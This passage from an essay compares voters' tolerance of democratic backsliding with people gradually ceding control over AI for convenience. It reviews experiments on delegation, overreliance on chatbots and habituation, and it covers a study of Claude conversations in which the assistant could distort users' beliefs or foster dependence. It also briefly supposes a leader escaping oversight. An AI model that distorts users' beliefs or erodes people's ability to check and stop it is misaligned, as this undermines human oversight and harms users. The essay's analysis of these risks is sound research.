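Grillo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Grossman and co-authors that found a different non-partisan reason for tolerance. Americans read about a governor who improperly appointed a judge to the state supreme court. Some accepted this from a governor of the other party if a majority had elected him, apparently because they saw him as carrying out the will of the people. This finding is harder to apply to AI because AI systems are not elected.

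### Hardship and crime

People might be more tempted to trade democracy for money than for competence. In *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, Mortenson and Nisbet (2025) showed 623 Americans pairs of invented countries in August 2024 and asked which country in each pair was closer to their ideal democracy. The countries varied in political equality, the rule of law, freedom of expression and economic well-being. On each, a country could treat everyone equally, favour a majority that included the respondent, or favour a majority at the respondent's expense.

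On average, respondents preferred equal treatment even to being in the favoured majority. But their choices also depended on the economy. When everyone in a country was doing well, respondents chose it more than half the time, whatever its courts were like. When they were among the economically disadvantaged, they chose it less than 55 percent of the time, even if it treated everyone equally under the law. Mortenson and Nisbet conclude that Americans' commitment to democratic principles depends on their material well-being.

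That conclusion is stronger than the percentages justify. People find a country less appealing if they would be poor there, which alone would lower the figures. A weaker commitment to the rule of law would instead show up as a smaller difference in appeal between countries with fair and unfair courts. In statistical tests, the effect of each principle did vary with economic conditions, but Mortenson and Nisbet acknowledge that they can't tell which influenced the other.

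The researchers also asked respondents which features they considered most essential to democracy. The answers predicted their choices poorly, and age and education predicted them better. Polls in which people say humans should stay in control of AI may be just as poor a guide to what they would give up.

Bordeleau (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom for a doctoral thesis, *Citizen Support for Democracy and Undemocratic Practices*. The experiment divided democracy into five parts, and respondents could trade each part for a stronger economy or less crime. They were least willing to compromise on elections and political rights, and more willing to give up accountability mechanisms, which let others check what a government does.

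Bordeleau also tested Braley and colleagues' explanation in the same countries and found that people's beliefs about their opponents explained little of their support for undemocratic practices. Fear of the other side may therefore matter less outside the United States, and other motives may matter more.

### The price of free elections

The strongest evidence against the voter comparison comes from research that left out politicians. In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) asked 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States to compare seven pairs of invented societies. The societies differed in whether they chose their government through free elections, the respondent's own income, the average income, inequality, public health insurance, and whether effort or personal connections mattered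 more for getting ahead.

In Brazil and France, free elections made respondents about 40 percentage points more likely to choose a society. In the United States, the increase was over 50 points. Adserà and colleagues put a price on free elections by comparing their effect on a society's rating with the effect of extra income. The table shows how much extra personal income, as a share of the country's average, would make up for losing each feature.

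| Feature | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health insurance | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Effort mattering more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| Lower inequality | 2% | 40% | 1% |

The average American would thus want an extra income of more than twice the national average, or about $13,000 a month, to give up free elections. But the incomes offered in the experiment ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so the estimated prices are about four to five times the width of that range. Calculating them requires assuming that each additional dollar matters as much as the last. The real price is higher if extra money matters less to people as they get richer, but it could be lower if respondents paid little attention to such modest differences in income.

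Other benefits might also persuade people to give up democracy more easily than money would. With everything else equal, about three-quarters of respondents favoured the democratic society. Adserà and colleagues estimate that most Brazilians and French people would prefer a society without democracy only if incomes there were roughly 400 percent higher, and most Americans only if they were 500 percent higher. Yet a slight majority of the French would choose a society without free elections if it offered public health insurance and rewarded effort while the democratic one did neither. Most Brazilians and Americans would still choose the democratic society in that case.

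Overall, these results suggest that people value democracy highly when they aren't choosing between parties. The results don't measure how much people value control over AI, which could be much less. People have grown up hearing that free elections matter, but few have had to think about who should be able to change or stop an AI system.

### Paying in instalments

Adserà and colleagues suggest that their findings may differ from Graham and Svolik's because people tolerate small violations of democratic norms but reject large ones. Candidates in Graham and Svolik's experiments committed minor violations, while Adserà and colleagues asked their own respondents about the complete loss of free elections. They conclude that leaders in middle- and high-income democracies would struggle to keep their supporters if they violated central democratic norms.

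A leader can achieve more in small steps than this implies. He can ask voters to accept a new way of appointing judges, and later a new map of electoral districts, without asking them to trade free elections for a higher income. Hungary is a high-income country, and Bordeleau notes that Orbán won a fourth term there in 2022 with a supermajority in the legislature.

Splitting the loss of democracy into small steps doesn't automatically lower the price people put on it. If 20 equal steps led to the end of free elections, and Americans priced them proportionally, each step would come to about 11 percent of an average income and the total would still be 219 percent. The total falls only if people price some steps below their share of the eventual loss. They might because they judge each step separately, or because the early steps affect parts of democracy they value less. Bordeleau's results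 support the second explanation, since people gave up accountability mechanisms more readily than elections. Leaders such as Erdoğan also weakened the courts long before they had any need to abolish elections.

The same could happen with AI, even if people would give up the ability to stop it only for a very large benefit. Audits, human review and the right to appeal to a person are roughly equivalent to accountability mechanisms in a democracy, and people might give them up for lower prices or better service. They could still switch a system off, but they would have fewer ways to find out when they should.

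## Convenience compared with partisanship

Lower prices and better service are forms of convenience. Partisanship, as researchers measured it in the experiments on voters, combines wanting a party's policies with loyalty to the party itself. People build an identity around a party and defend it against criticism, whereas convenience benefits each person directly, many times a day.

### Excusing a violation and not asking about it

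A lifelong Democrat may introduce herself as one and take criticism of the party personally, but few people feel that attached to saving twenty minutes on email. Attachment to a party may help explain why Graham and Svolik's respondents partly excused violations by their own party, even though most could recognise such behaviour as undemocratic.

Someone who delegates to an AI for convenience has little to defend. If a friend tells her that her AI assistant has been agreeing to fees she never saw, she can switch that feature off without admitting that her side was wrong. But she might never have checked for such fees if her friend hadn't told her. People who delegate for convenience may not ask whether a violation matters, a question partisans already have an answer to.

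Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found something like this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants could answer or decline each of six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who could consult it. In a later experiment, AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while participants' confidence more than doubled. The results were similar whether participants asked for the advice or it simply appeared on the screen.

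These participants seem to have stopped asking whether they knew enough to answer; they weren't making excuses for the AI. But a wrong answer about a film harms nobody, and participants always had the final say, so the experiments show how easily people skip a check rather than how much control they would give up.

### A private gain and a shared loss

Convenience also differs from partisanship in who receives the benefit. In a hypothetical example, delegating to AI saves each of 100 million people $500 a year, but if they all delegate, each loses control over AI that she values at $2,000 a year. The loss grows in proportion to the number who delegate and falls equally on everyone, including those who don't delegate.

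One person's decision to delegate costs her $2,000 divided by 100 million, or $0.00002 a year. She saves $500, so she delegates. Everyone else does the same, and each person ends up $1,500 a year worse off than if nobody had delegated.

| Share of people who delegate | Yearly result for someone who delegates | Yearly result for someone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$300 | −$200 |
| 25% | $0 | −$500 |
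| 50% | −$500 | −$1,000 |
| Nearly 100% | −$1,500 | −$2,000 |

In every row, people who delegate are $500 better off than those who don't. Until a quarter of the population delegates, they are also better off than they were before anyone did, so early users can truthfully say that AI has improved their lives. Beyond that point, they would all prefer that nobody had started, but none of them would gain by stopping alone.

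Concern for other people could change the result. Each decision to delegate costs the whole country $2,000, because 100 million people lose $0.00002 each. Someone who cared a quarter as much about other people's losses as about her own would be indifferent between delegating and not delegating. But she would have to know about the harm, which is spread too thinly for any one person to notice.

The example overstates the loss of control, because much delegation takes no control away from anyone. But it understates the pressure to delegate, since firms that keep people in charge may also lose business to competitors that don't.

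### Why a vote is different

A single vote rarely decides anything either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a norm-breaker's policies are worth $5,000 more to a voter than his rival's, but his violation of democratic norms would cost her $8,000. Her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. On average, voting for the rival costs her $0.0005 in policy and saves her $0.0008 in damage to democracy. Both amounts are trivial, but they are reduced by the same factor, so the violation still outweighs the policy benefit. Nobody pays her $500 to vote for the norm-breaker, so she is free to vote as she thinks best.

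When she delegates, her own choice adds very little to the loss of control, but she receives the whole $500 whatever anyone else does. She therefore delegates even though she values control four times as much as the money. Self-interest alone would stop her only if she valued avoiding the full loss of control at $50 billion a year.

A vote for a norm-breaking politician is therefore better evidence of a person's priorities than her use of AI. Partisans who stay with him have put policy or party ahead of the norm, at least for that election. But someone who delegates to AI may care far more about control than about convenience and still behave as if she didn't. People could therefore lose control over AI without being willing to trade it away.

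The same people might well vote for a rule against delegating. In that vote, each would weigh $2,000 against $500, and the tiny chance of casting the deciding vote would shrink both amounts equally. They would support the rule and keep delegating until it passed. They would not be hypocrites, any more than someone who supports higher taxes without donating to the treasury.

### What people would want in return for giving up AI

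The invented saving of $500 is within the range of real estimates. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that the average user would want $124.50 a month, or about $1,500 a year. The median was about $11 a month, and 12 percent of respondents turned down even $500.

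Convenience therefore seems to be a weak motive for many users and a very strong one for a few. Half of users said they would go without AI for a month for roughly the price of lunch. But the median amount had been only a few dollars the previous July, and people who used AI regularly or for work valued it more. The offers were hypothetical, and the answers reflect everything people like about AI, including uses that don't reduce their control.

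Using AI can also make people less willing to stop using it. Pam Dean told New England Public Media (2026) about reaching the message limit on a free account: "You're stuck in the middle of something and then you couldn't continue." She now pays for both ChatGPT and Claude.

### Privacy for small rewards

Long before chatbots, people were giving up privacy they said they valued for very little. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of MIT students who were choosing a digital wallet, the software that would hold their Bitcoin. The first version of the research, *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017), reports that students who said they cared about privacy readily disclosed private data for small incentives. It also reports that slight differences in the effort needed to find a more private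 option affected students' choices, and that irrelevant but reassuring information about privacy made them less likely to avoid surveillance. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people don't seem willing "to take expensive actions or even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

Privacy isn't the same as control over AI, but giving up either brings an immediate benefit and a vague, later harm. The second finding is the most useful here because the researchers created some of the differences in effort by listing the featured wallets in random order. If the order of a list can change what people choose, many of them probably hadn't weighed privacy against convenience and decided that convenience mattered more. A different order might have led them to protect their privacy just as easily. That is encouraging, but the company selling a product usually decides the order.

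### Following wrong answers

People who consult AI often accept what it tells them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on reasoning problems, many of which had a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly.

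According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone in the first experiment got about 46 percent of the problems right. Those with access to a chatbot got 71 percent right when it was correct and about 31 percent when it was wrong. Participants who opened the chat followed the chatbot's correct advice more than 90 percent of the time and its wrong advice about 80 percent of the time.

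Following a chatbot is often sensible, and these participants had no reason to suspect that somebody had tampered with theirs. The comparison with voters depends more on whether they would stop following it once they had a stronger reason to avoid mistakes. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave rewarded correct answers and told participants after each problem whether they had been right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that this made people far more likely to override wrong advice. A faulty chatbot still reduced their accuracy, though.

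Marcoccia and colleagues found that money had a similar but smaller effect. When they paid ten cents for a correct answer and deducted ten for a wrong one, participants asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of correct answers rose from 10 to 17 percent. Participants still almost never declined to answer. In the next experiment, reminders of the stakes before every question raised the share of declined answers from 2 to 8 percent, but people without AI declined 41 percent of the time.

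### Disempowerment in real conversations

Laboratory puzzles can't show what people hand over to AI in their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies this using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

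They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what somebody values, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model removed those that were plainly irrelevant, and a stronger one rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

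Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076 percent of conversations. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

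Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations. Some said they instantly regretted a message or that "it wasn't me". The percentage is probably an undercount, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

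Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret, but above average when they had come to believe something false. Users apparently objected when they noticed that something had gone wrong, and otherwise liked the replies. However, the ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

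This is weaker evidence about convenience than it appears. The riskiest subjects were personal ones, where people often wanted reassurance or a judgment of someone else's behaviour as much as they wanted to save time. Software, where AI probably appeals mainly because it saves work, carried the least risk by this measure. But the measure concerns a person's beliefs and values, not her control over AI. A programmer who no longer understands the code AI writes for her has lost some ability to check it, but all her conversations could still get the lowest risk rating.

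### Paying to keep a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that people don't always choose convenience by handing over a decision when somebody else could make it slightly better. In their experiment at the University of Zurich, one participant, the principal, could keep the right to run a project or hand it to another, the agent. Whoever held the right chose between two versions of the project and decided how much effort to put in. More effort cost more but made success more likely.

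Each principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over the project. At that level of effort, she was indifferent between keeping the project and delegating it. The researchers later turned each option into a lottery with the same possible payments and probabilities, without mentioning who had made the decisions, and asked how much each lottery was worth to her. If she had cared only about the payments, she should have valued both lotteries equally.

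Principals valued the lottery from delegating a decision 16.7 percent more on average than the lottery from keeping it, so they had required a better deal before they would delegate. Of the 69 principals, 83 percent put a positive value on keeping the decision. They would give up more to keep it when the stakes were higher and when the agent's interests were closer to their own. If people feel the same way about AI, some will want to keep important decisions even when they believe the system's goals match their own.

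A preference of this size would stop people from delegating for small gains, but probably not when AI does an afternoon's work in a minute. The agents were also people, and taking orders from another person may be more unpleasant than relying on software. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants followed the AI's advice 83 percent of the time and a person's 65 percent of the time.

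### Products that users wish did not exist

People may also keep using a product they would like to be rid of. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate a social media account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.

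The researchers then asked about an arrangement in which all participating students at the same university would deactivate together. They promised to carry it out if they recruited two-thirds of the students there. Instead of wanting payment, users were on average willing to pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. By this measure, 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed. Many said they stayed because they were afraid of missing out. The published version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), also concludes that users gain by the usual measure but lose once the harm of being left out is counted.

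These users resemble the 100 million people in the invented example, who each do better by delegating but would prefer that nobody did. But a student can avoid being left out by joining TikTok, whereas nobody in the example can avoid the loss of control by delegating. People therefore have an extra reason to join social media that they may not have for delegating to AI.

Whether people would prefer a world without AI probably depends on how it is used. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated their TikTok experiment with map apps and found that people were glad those existed, presumably because one driver's use of a map app does little harm to drivers without one. An AI system that plans a holiday is like a map app in this respect. One that writes job applications is more like TikTok, because applicants who write their own may fall behind those who use AI to send out hundreds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues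 asked people only about giving up AI while others kept it, so their estimates of its value could be high even if many users would prefer a world without it.

### Worry and use

New England Public Media reports that most Americans use AI even if they worry about how it will affect their daily lives. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 51 percent said they used AI to research things they were curious about. People with serious worries may still use AI because, as the invented example shows, one person who stops gives up all of its benefits and has almost no effect on what happens to society.

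Worrying about AI is also different from wanting control over it. Someone may worry about losing her job, or about her children's homework, without any view on who should be able to check or stop an AI system. To learn how much people want that ability, researchers would have to ask what they would give up for it, as Adserà and colleagues did for free elections. The choice would also have to apply to everyone, because a question about a person's own account would mostly measure convenience.

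### Whether convenience is easier to reverse

People who have no loyalty to defend should be quicker to change their minds when the facts contradict them. Jones and colleagues tested this by having participants discuss five questions, mostly about science and probability, with an AI adviser. The adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Overall, participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable adviser 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Those who didn't learn the answers followed the reliable adviser 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent, so they trusted the unreliable adviser at least as much.

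When people got feedback, a few conversations were enough to change their behaviour. In the first experiment, which had 123 participants, the unreliable adviser persuaded 56 percent of those who disagreed with it on the first question and 35 percent on the fourth. But when people were very unsure about the last question, it persuaded 61 percent, even though it had just given four wrong answers in a row. People were easiest to mislead on the subjects they knew least about, which are also the ones they have most reason to seek advice on.

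Frequent use ought to help people learn. Americans elect their House representatives every two years, while somebody who delegates five small tasks a day to an AI makes that choice about 3,650 times between elections. She has far more chances than a voter to correct a mistake, provided she finds out how the tasks turned out. Otherwise, delegating can become a habit, and few of the choices matter enough for her to stop and think.

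Compared with partisanship, convenience probably makes it easier to change people's minds but harder to change what they do. A partisan may refuse to admit that her side did wrong, but once she does, she gives up almost nothing by voting against it. Someone who delegates to AI may readily agree that people are losing too much control, but acting on that belief takes time and money every day and achieves very little unless others join her. Persuading people one at a time is therefore unlikely to be enough. Rules that bind everyone have better prospects, because people could support one, as they did in the data centre votes, without helping a party they oppose.

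This advantage would shrink if people became loyal to AI systems. Sharma and colleagues found that some users treated Claude as a romantic partner, with a name and an anniversary, and were distressed at the thought of losing it. Others relied on it in place of a therapist. Severe attachment was rare, but these users could lose more than convenience from limits on AI. Like partisans, they might excuse behaviour by their own AI system that they would condemn in another.

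## Whether losses of control would be seen

Many of Graham and Svolik's respondents chose the norm-breaker even though they could see what he had done and probably knew it was undemocratic, so more information would probably have changed little. People who are losing control over AI may not see it happening, and so may never decide whether to tolerate it. In that case, we can learn little from the experiments on voters about how these people would respond once they saw the loss, and simply informing them might help more than it does in politics.

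### Three ways to miss a loss

People can miss a loss of control because nobody has the information, because they have the information but don't recognise the loss, or because they recognised it long ago and have grown used to it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres started using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The share of these patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. A doctor can't see the growths she misses, so she would have had no way to notice the change until somebody compared the rates.

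The study was observational, and the doctors' workload or patients may have changed at the same time, so AI may not account for the whole fall. The doctors apparently lost a skill rather than a say in how hospitals use AI. But doctors who have become worse at finding growths themselves are less able to check a system that finds them.

Sometimes nobody knows how to get the information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors enforcing a nuclear treaty measured the neutrons coming from warheads to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No comparable instrument can show in advance, to the satisfaction of experts on both sides, what harm a military AI system might do.

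In other cases people have the facts but don't see a loss of control. A woman who applies for a loan may get a letter saying that software made the decision and that nobody at the bank can change it. She reads it as news about her loan and is pleased that the answer took only a minute. Similarly, the people who gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude could read every word of them.

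People can also get used to a loss they once resented. In a warehouse where software sets the shifts and no supervisor can change them, workers might complain at every meeting in the first year. Five years later, nobody might bring it up, and half the staff might never have known another system, even though a cancelled shift still disrupts a weekend just as much.

One way to tell these cases apart is to give people the facts and see what they do. If doctors start practising without AI once they learn their detection rates, they had lacked information. If the loan applicant objects only after somebody points out that the bank couldn't correct a mistake, she had not understood what the letter meant. The warehouse workers would learn nothing from either conversation, because they already know what is happening. That makes them the most like partisan voters, but the resemblance is loose. Each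 election gives a partisan a new reason to excuse his party, whereas the workers may simply have stopped comparing their situation with an earlier one.

### Leaders who hide their aims

The contrast with politics is less sharp than Graham and Svolik's experiment suggests, because real leaders don't give voters a list of their violations. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that people who defend democracy are prepared for obvious threats, such as violent takeovers, but have more trouble interpreting threats that come through seemingly legal and democratic channels, and then disagree about how to respond. These defenders are judges, journalists and scholars, so even people who follow the news have this difficulty.

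*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models how closet autocrats pass for ordinary reformers. Grillo and colleagues give payoffs for this model that can be used to work out how much citizens' uncertainty matters.

A reform has a size r between 0 and 1, and the leader then moves policy as far as the reform allows, to r. Citizens want policy to be at w. If they keep him, they lose the square of the distance between r and w, and they lose a further r² if he turns out to be a closet autocrat. If they replace him, policy stays at 0 and they lose w². When the chance that he is a closet autocrat is h, they keep him as long as

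(r − w)² + hr² ≤ w²

which simplifies to

r ≤ 2w / (1 + h)

When w is 0.4 and h is 0.25, citizens accept any reform up to 0.64. They accept a reform of 0.6 because their expected loss is 0.13, slightly less than the 0.16 they would lose by replacing the leader. But if the leader is a closet autocrat, they lose 0.40. If they had known he was one, they would have accepted reforms only up to 0.4 and would have replaced him.

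The outcome in this model therefore depends on information, and these citizens aren't tolerating anything they can see. *'Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,' professor says* (The Stanford Daily, 2021) covers a talk in which Nalepa made this point and added that countries become more vulnerable as citizens' preferences become more polarized. The formula gives one reason, since citizens who want a bigger change in policy (a higher w) accept a bigger reform.

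Chiopris and her co-authors report that a survey experiment in Poland clearly supports the model. In *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability*, Chiopris and Nalepa (2024) examine evidence from around the time of the 2019 Polish elections. They find that when people were unsure what an incumbent intended, those with less experience of living under democracy were more likely to re-elect one who was making sweeping changes. If something similar is true of AI, people who have never dealt with a human official may be slower to suspect that anything is missing.

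Party loyalty also affects how people judge a party's intentions. In another Polish experiment, *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, supporters of the party proposing to change checks and balances thought it meant well, while its opponents thought it meant harm. Participants were fairly vigilant about such changes, but less so about an administrative reform. People may therefore be less vigilant about losing control to AI, because replacing clerks with software looks much more like an administrative reform than like an attack on the courts.

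If the head of an AI company secretly wanted to escape all oversight, the public would be in roughly the same position as these citizens, and a leaked memo might be enough to change its mind. But in diffuse erosion, learning about people's intentions could make matters worse. In the example above, citizens who become certain that the leader is not a closet autocrat raise their limit from 0.64 to 0.8. An AI company that convinced everyone of its good intentions might likewise be allowed to automate more, even though those intentions would not prevent an accidental loss of control.

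### Going ahead without permission

Leaders can also gain power without asking for it. In *The Politician's Province*, Howell and Wolton (2018) compare two ways for an executive to move into a new area of policy. He can ask the legislature for authority, as President Nicolas Sarkozy did in 2008 when he wanted to name the head of French public broadcasting. Or he can act first and hope nobody stops him, as President George W. Bush did when he created a new status of "enemy combatant" for prisoners captured in Afghanistan.

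It is easier for an executive to act first than to bargain with a legislature for authority, but a court may overturn what he has done. If it doesn't, his action becomes a precedent that protects him and his successors when they do the same thing. This authority is narrower than what a legislature would have granted, since it covers only the particular action taken. Still, if courts overturned 3 in 10 such actions, an executive who tried ten would end up with about seven new powers that the legislature never voted on.

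Grillo and colleagues describe this route as partly hidden from the public. Bush's policy was public, though, and in Howell and Wolton's model voters respond to what the incumbent does. People are more likely to overlook that a single action can also settle who has the authority to act next time. A request to a legislature at least produces a debate and a vote, which give opponents a date to organise around.

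Most delegation to AI resembles acting without asking permission first. A hospital that starts letting software decide which patients to call back doesn't usually seek a parliament's approval. If no regulator objects in the first year, other hospitals can cite its example, and by the time somebody asks whether software should make this decision, the practice is standard. Patients may have known about the software all along without realising that its use was setting a precedent.

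### Excuses and inattention

An incumbent who can't hide a power grab can try to disguise it as a defence of democracy. In *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, Bor and Mazepus (2026) tested whether this disguise works, with 5,008 participants in the United States and Poland.

The 3,008 Americans read a short mock news article in the days before the 2024 presidential election. It described a state law, supposedly meant to prevent fraud, that let the Secretary of State appoint special commissioners in any county and order new elections. The researchers varied which party had passed the law and whether and how its spokesperson defended it. Some respondents read the spokesperson's claim that the party had a mandate from the voters, others read a claim that the opposing party was plotting fraud, and the rest read that the party had declined to comment. In every version, an opposition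 politician and a non-partisan group criticised the law.

Neither excuse had a detectable effect on support for the law. On a scale from 0 to 1, the appeal to a mandate raised support by 0.004 and the accusation against the other party raised it by 0.01. The study was large enough to rule out all but small effects. Support was 0.10 higher when respondents' own party had passed the law.

In Poland, Bor and Mazepus had participants read an article about a plan to take control of public broadcasting. They asked anyone who missed who was behind the plan, or why, to reread it. This time, the accusation against the other party raised support by 0.04, while the appeal to a mandate still had no clear effect. The excuses raised support only among supporters of the party making them, by 0.06 and 0.08, which was less than the 0.20 effect of belonging to the party.

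So pro-democratic excuses seem to do little to disguise norm-breaking. But all the respondents had also read criticism of the plan, so the results don't show what happens when people hear only the excuse. That may be the usual situation with AI. When an insurer automates its claims, for example, customers get a letter about faster service that includes no criticism of the change.

The Americans resisted excuses, but many of them also missed basic facts in the article. They knew that questions about it would follow, yet only 56 percent correctly identified which party had passed the law, and 59 percent the reason the party's spokesperson had given. Some of these people were probably guessing, since each question had three possible answers. If everyone who didn't know the party guessed at random, only about a third actually knew it. Average support for the law was close to the middle of the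 scale, although non-partisan critics in the article said it would let the governor "usurp control over election results".

Respondents in Graham and Svolik's experiment saw each violation listed in a candidate's record, where it was hard to miss. When people read something closer to a newspaper, many missed who had done what. Some of the tolerance that voters show in real elections may therefore be inattention. If so, voters are more like AI users than the experiments with invented candidates imply, and those experiments are a poorer guide to both groups. But attentive readers were still partisan. The effect of party on support rose from 0.10 to 0.27 when the analysis was limited to Americans who had taken in the details, although this comparison is less reliable than the full experiment.

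### Whether slow change escapes notice

The evidence that people overlook slow changes is patchier than the cliché of the frog in gradually heated water suggests.

An experiment that seemed to show directly that people overlook misconduct more readily when it grows gradually has not held up. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked people to approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in photographed jars of pennies. Approvers earned more for accepting high estimates, with a small risk of a fine if an estimate was badly wrong. Every jar held about $10. For half of the 76 participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the rest, they jumped from $10 to $14 in the eleventh round. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates. The group that had seen the gradual rise reportedly approved 52 percent of them, compared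 with 24 percent for the other group.

In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers account for the data behind papers they wrote with Gino, that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. Three months later Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after finding that she had committed academic misconduct, according to New England News Collaborative (2025). Gino said the finding shocked her, and she sued the university. Harvard's decision doesn't by itself show that anything was wrong with the penny-jar results, but the failed replication is reason enough not to rely on them.

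Yeung's experiment, in which people were slower to remove a governor who began with mild violations, is better evidence that the order of events matters. But the respondents read a description of every violation, so they may have noticed them all and still been slower to act.

Wrongdoers don't always proceed gradually, either. Jacobs, in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, describes four experiments that contradict the belief that people become corrupt in small steps. The experiments concern people's own conduct, not what they notice in others. If organisations behave the same way, some will drop human review all at once, which outsiders would find easier to spot than a gradual change.

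### Getting used to it

Research on the weather gives better evidence that people grow used to a change. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts by people in the United States from March 2014 to November 2016. For each county and week of the year, they compared temperatures with the average for 1981 to 1990 and counted how many posts mentioned the weather.

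People commented more on extreme temperatures that were unusual for the place and season. After the same unusual cold recurred for more than five years, they stopped commenting on it. The researchers calculated that people judge what weather is normal by what they experienced between two and eight years ago, with the most recent of those years counting most.

People might have stopped commenting because they no longer minded the weather. To check, the researchers measured how positive or negative people's language was in posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made the language more negative, and this effect did not fade after five to ten years. People had apparently stopped finding the weather surprising but still disliked it as much.

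A moving baseline can hide a very large change. In a hypothetical country, people make all the important decisions at first, and their share then falls by 2 percentage points a year. Someone who compares the present share with the average from two to eight years ago never sees a fall of more than 10 points, because that average is about the share five years ago. After 40 years, people make only 20 percent of the decisions, but she compares this with 30 percent and so sees a fall of 10 points instead of 80.

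Moore and colleagues did a similar calculation using climate projections for the rest of this century, assuming high emissions. They estimated that about a quarter of years would seem cooler than expected, even as the country grew much hotter, because people's idea of normal would shift too.

People who have stopped talking about a problem may still want it fixed. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the study it covers doesn't show whether people's changing sense of normal weather affects their views on climate change, which depend on many other things, including their politics. Similarly, someone who no longer complains about automated phone lines might still vote for a law guaranteeing the right to speak to a person.

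### Categories that stretch

People's definitions can also change. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers had warned them or offered them money to be consistent. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people started to count milder cases.

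For AI, this could work in either direction. If obvious abuses became rare, people might become more sensitive to small ones, which would help them keep control. But automation makes human decisions rarer, so people who want to see a human in charge may start to count cases they would once have dismissed, such as an employee who approves 400 recommendations an hour without opening them. An organisation could report for years, and sincerely believe, that people make all its final decisions, while requiring less and less human judgment for something to count as a decision.

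People see slow changes more easily when they look at them in a different form. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which some participants saw a chart of a town's temperature over the years and others saw a chart of whether its lake had frozen each winter. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the research, the trends in the two charts were equally strong. People who saw the lake chart still thought that climate change had affected the town more and that its temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures.

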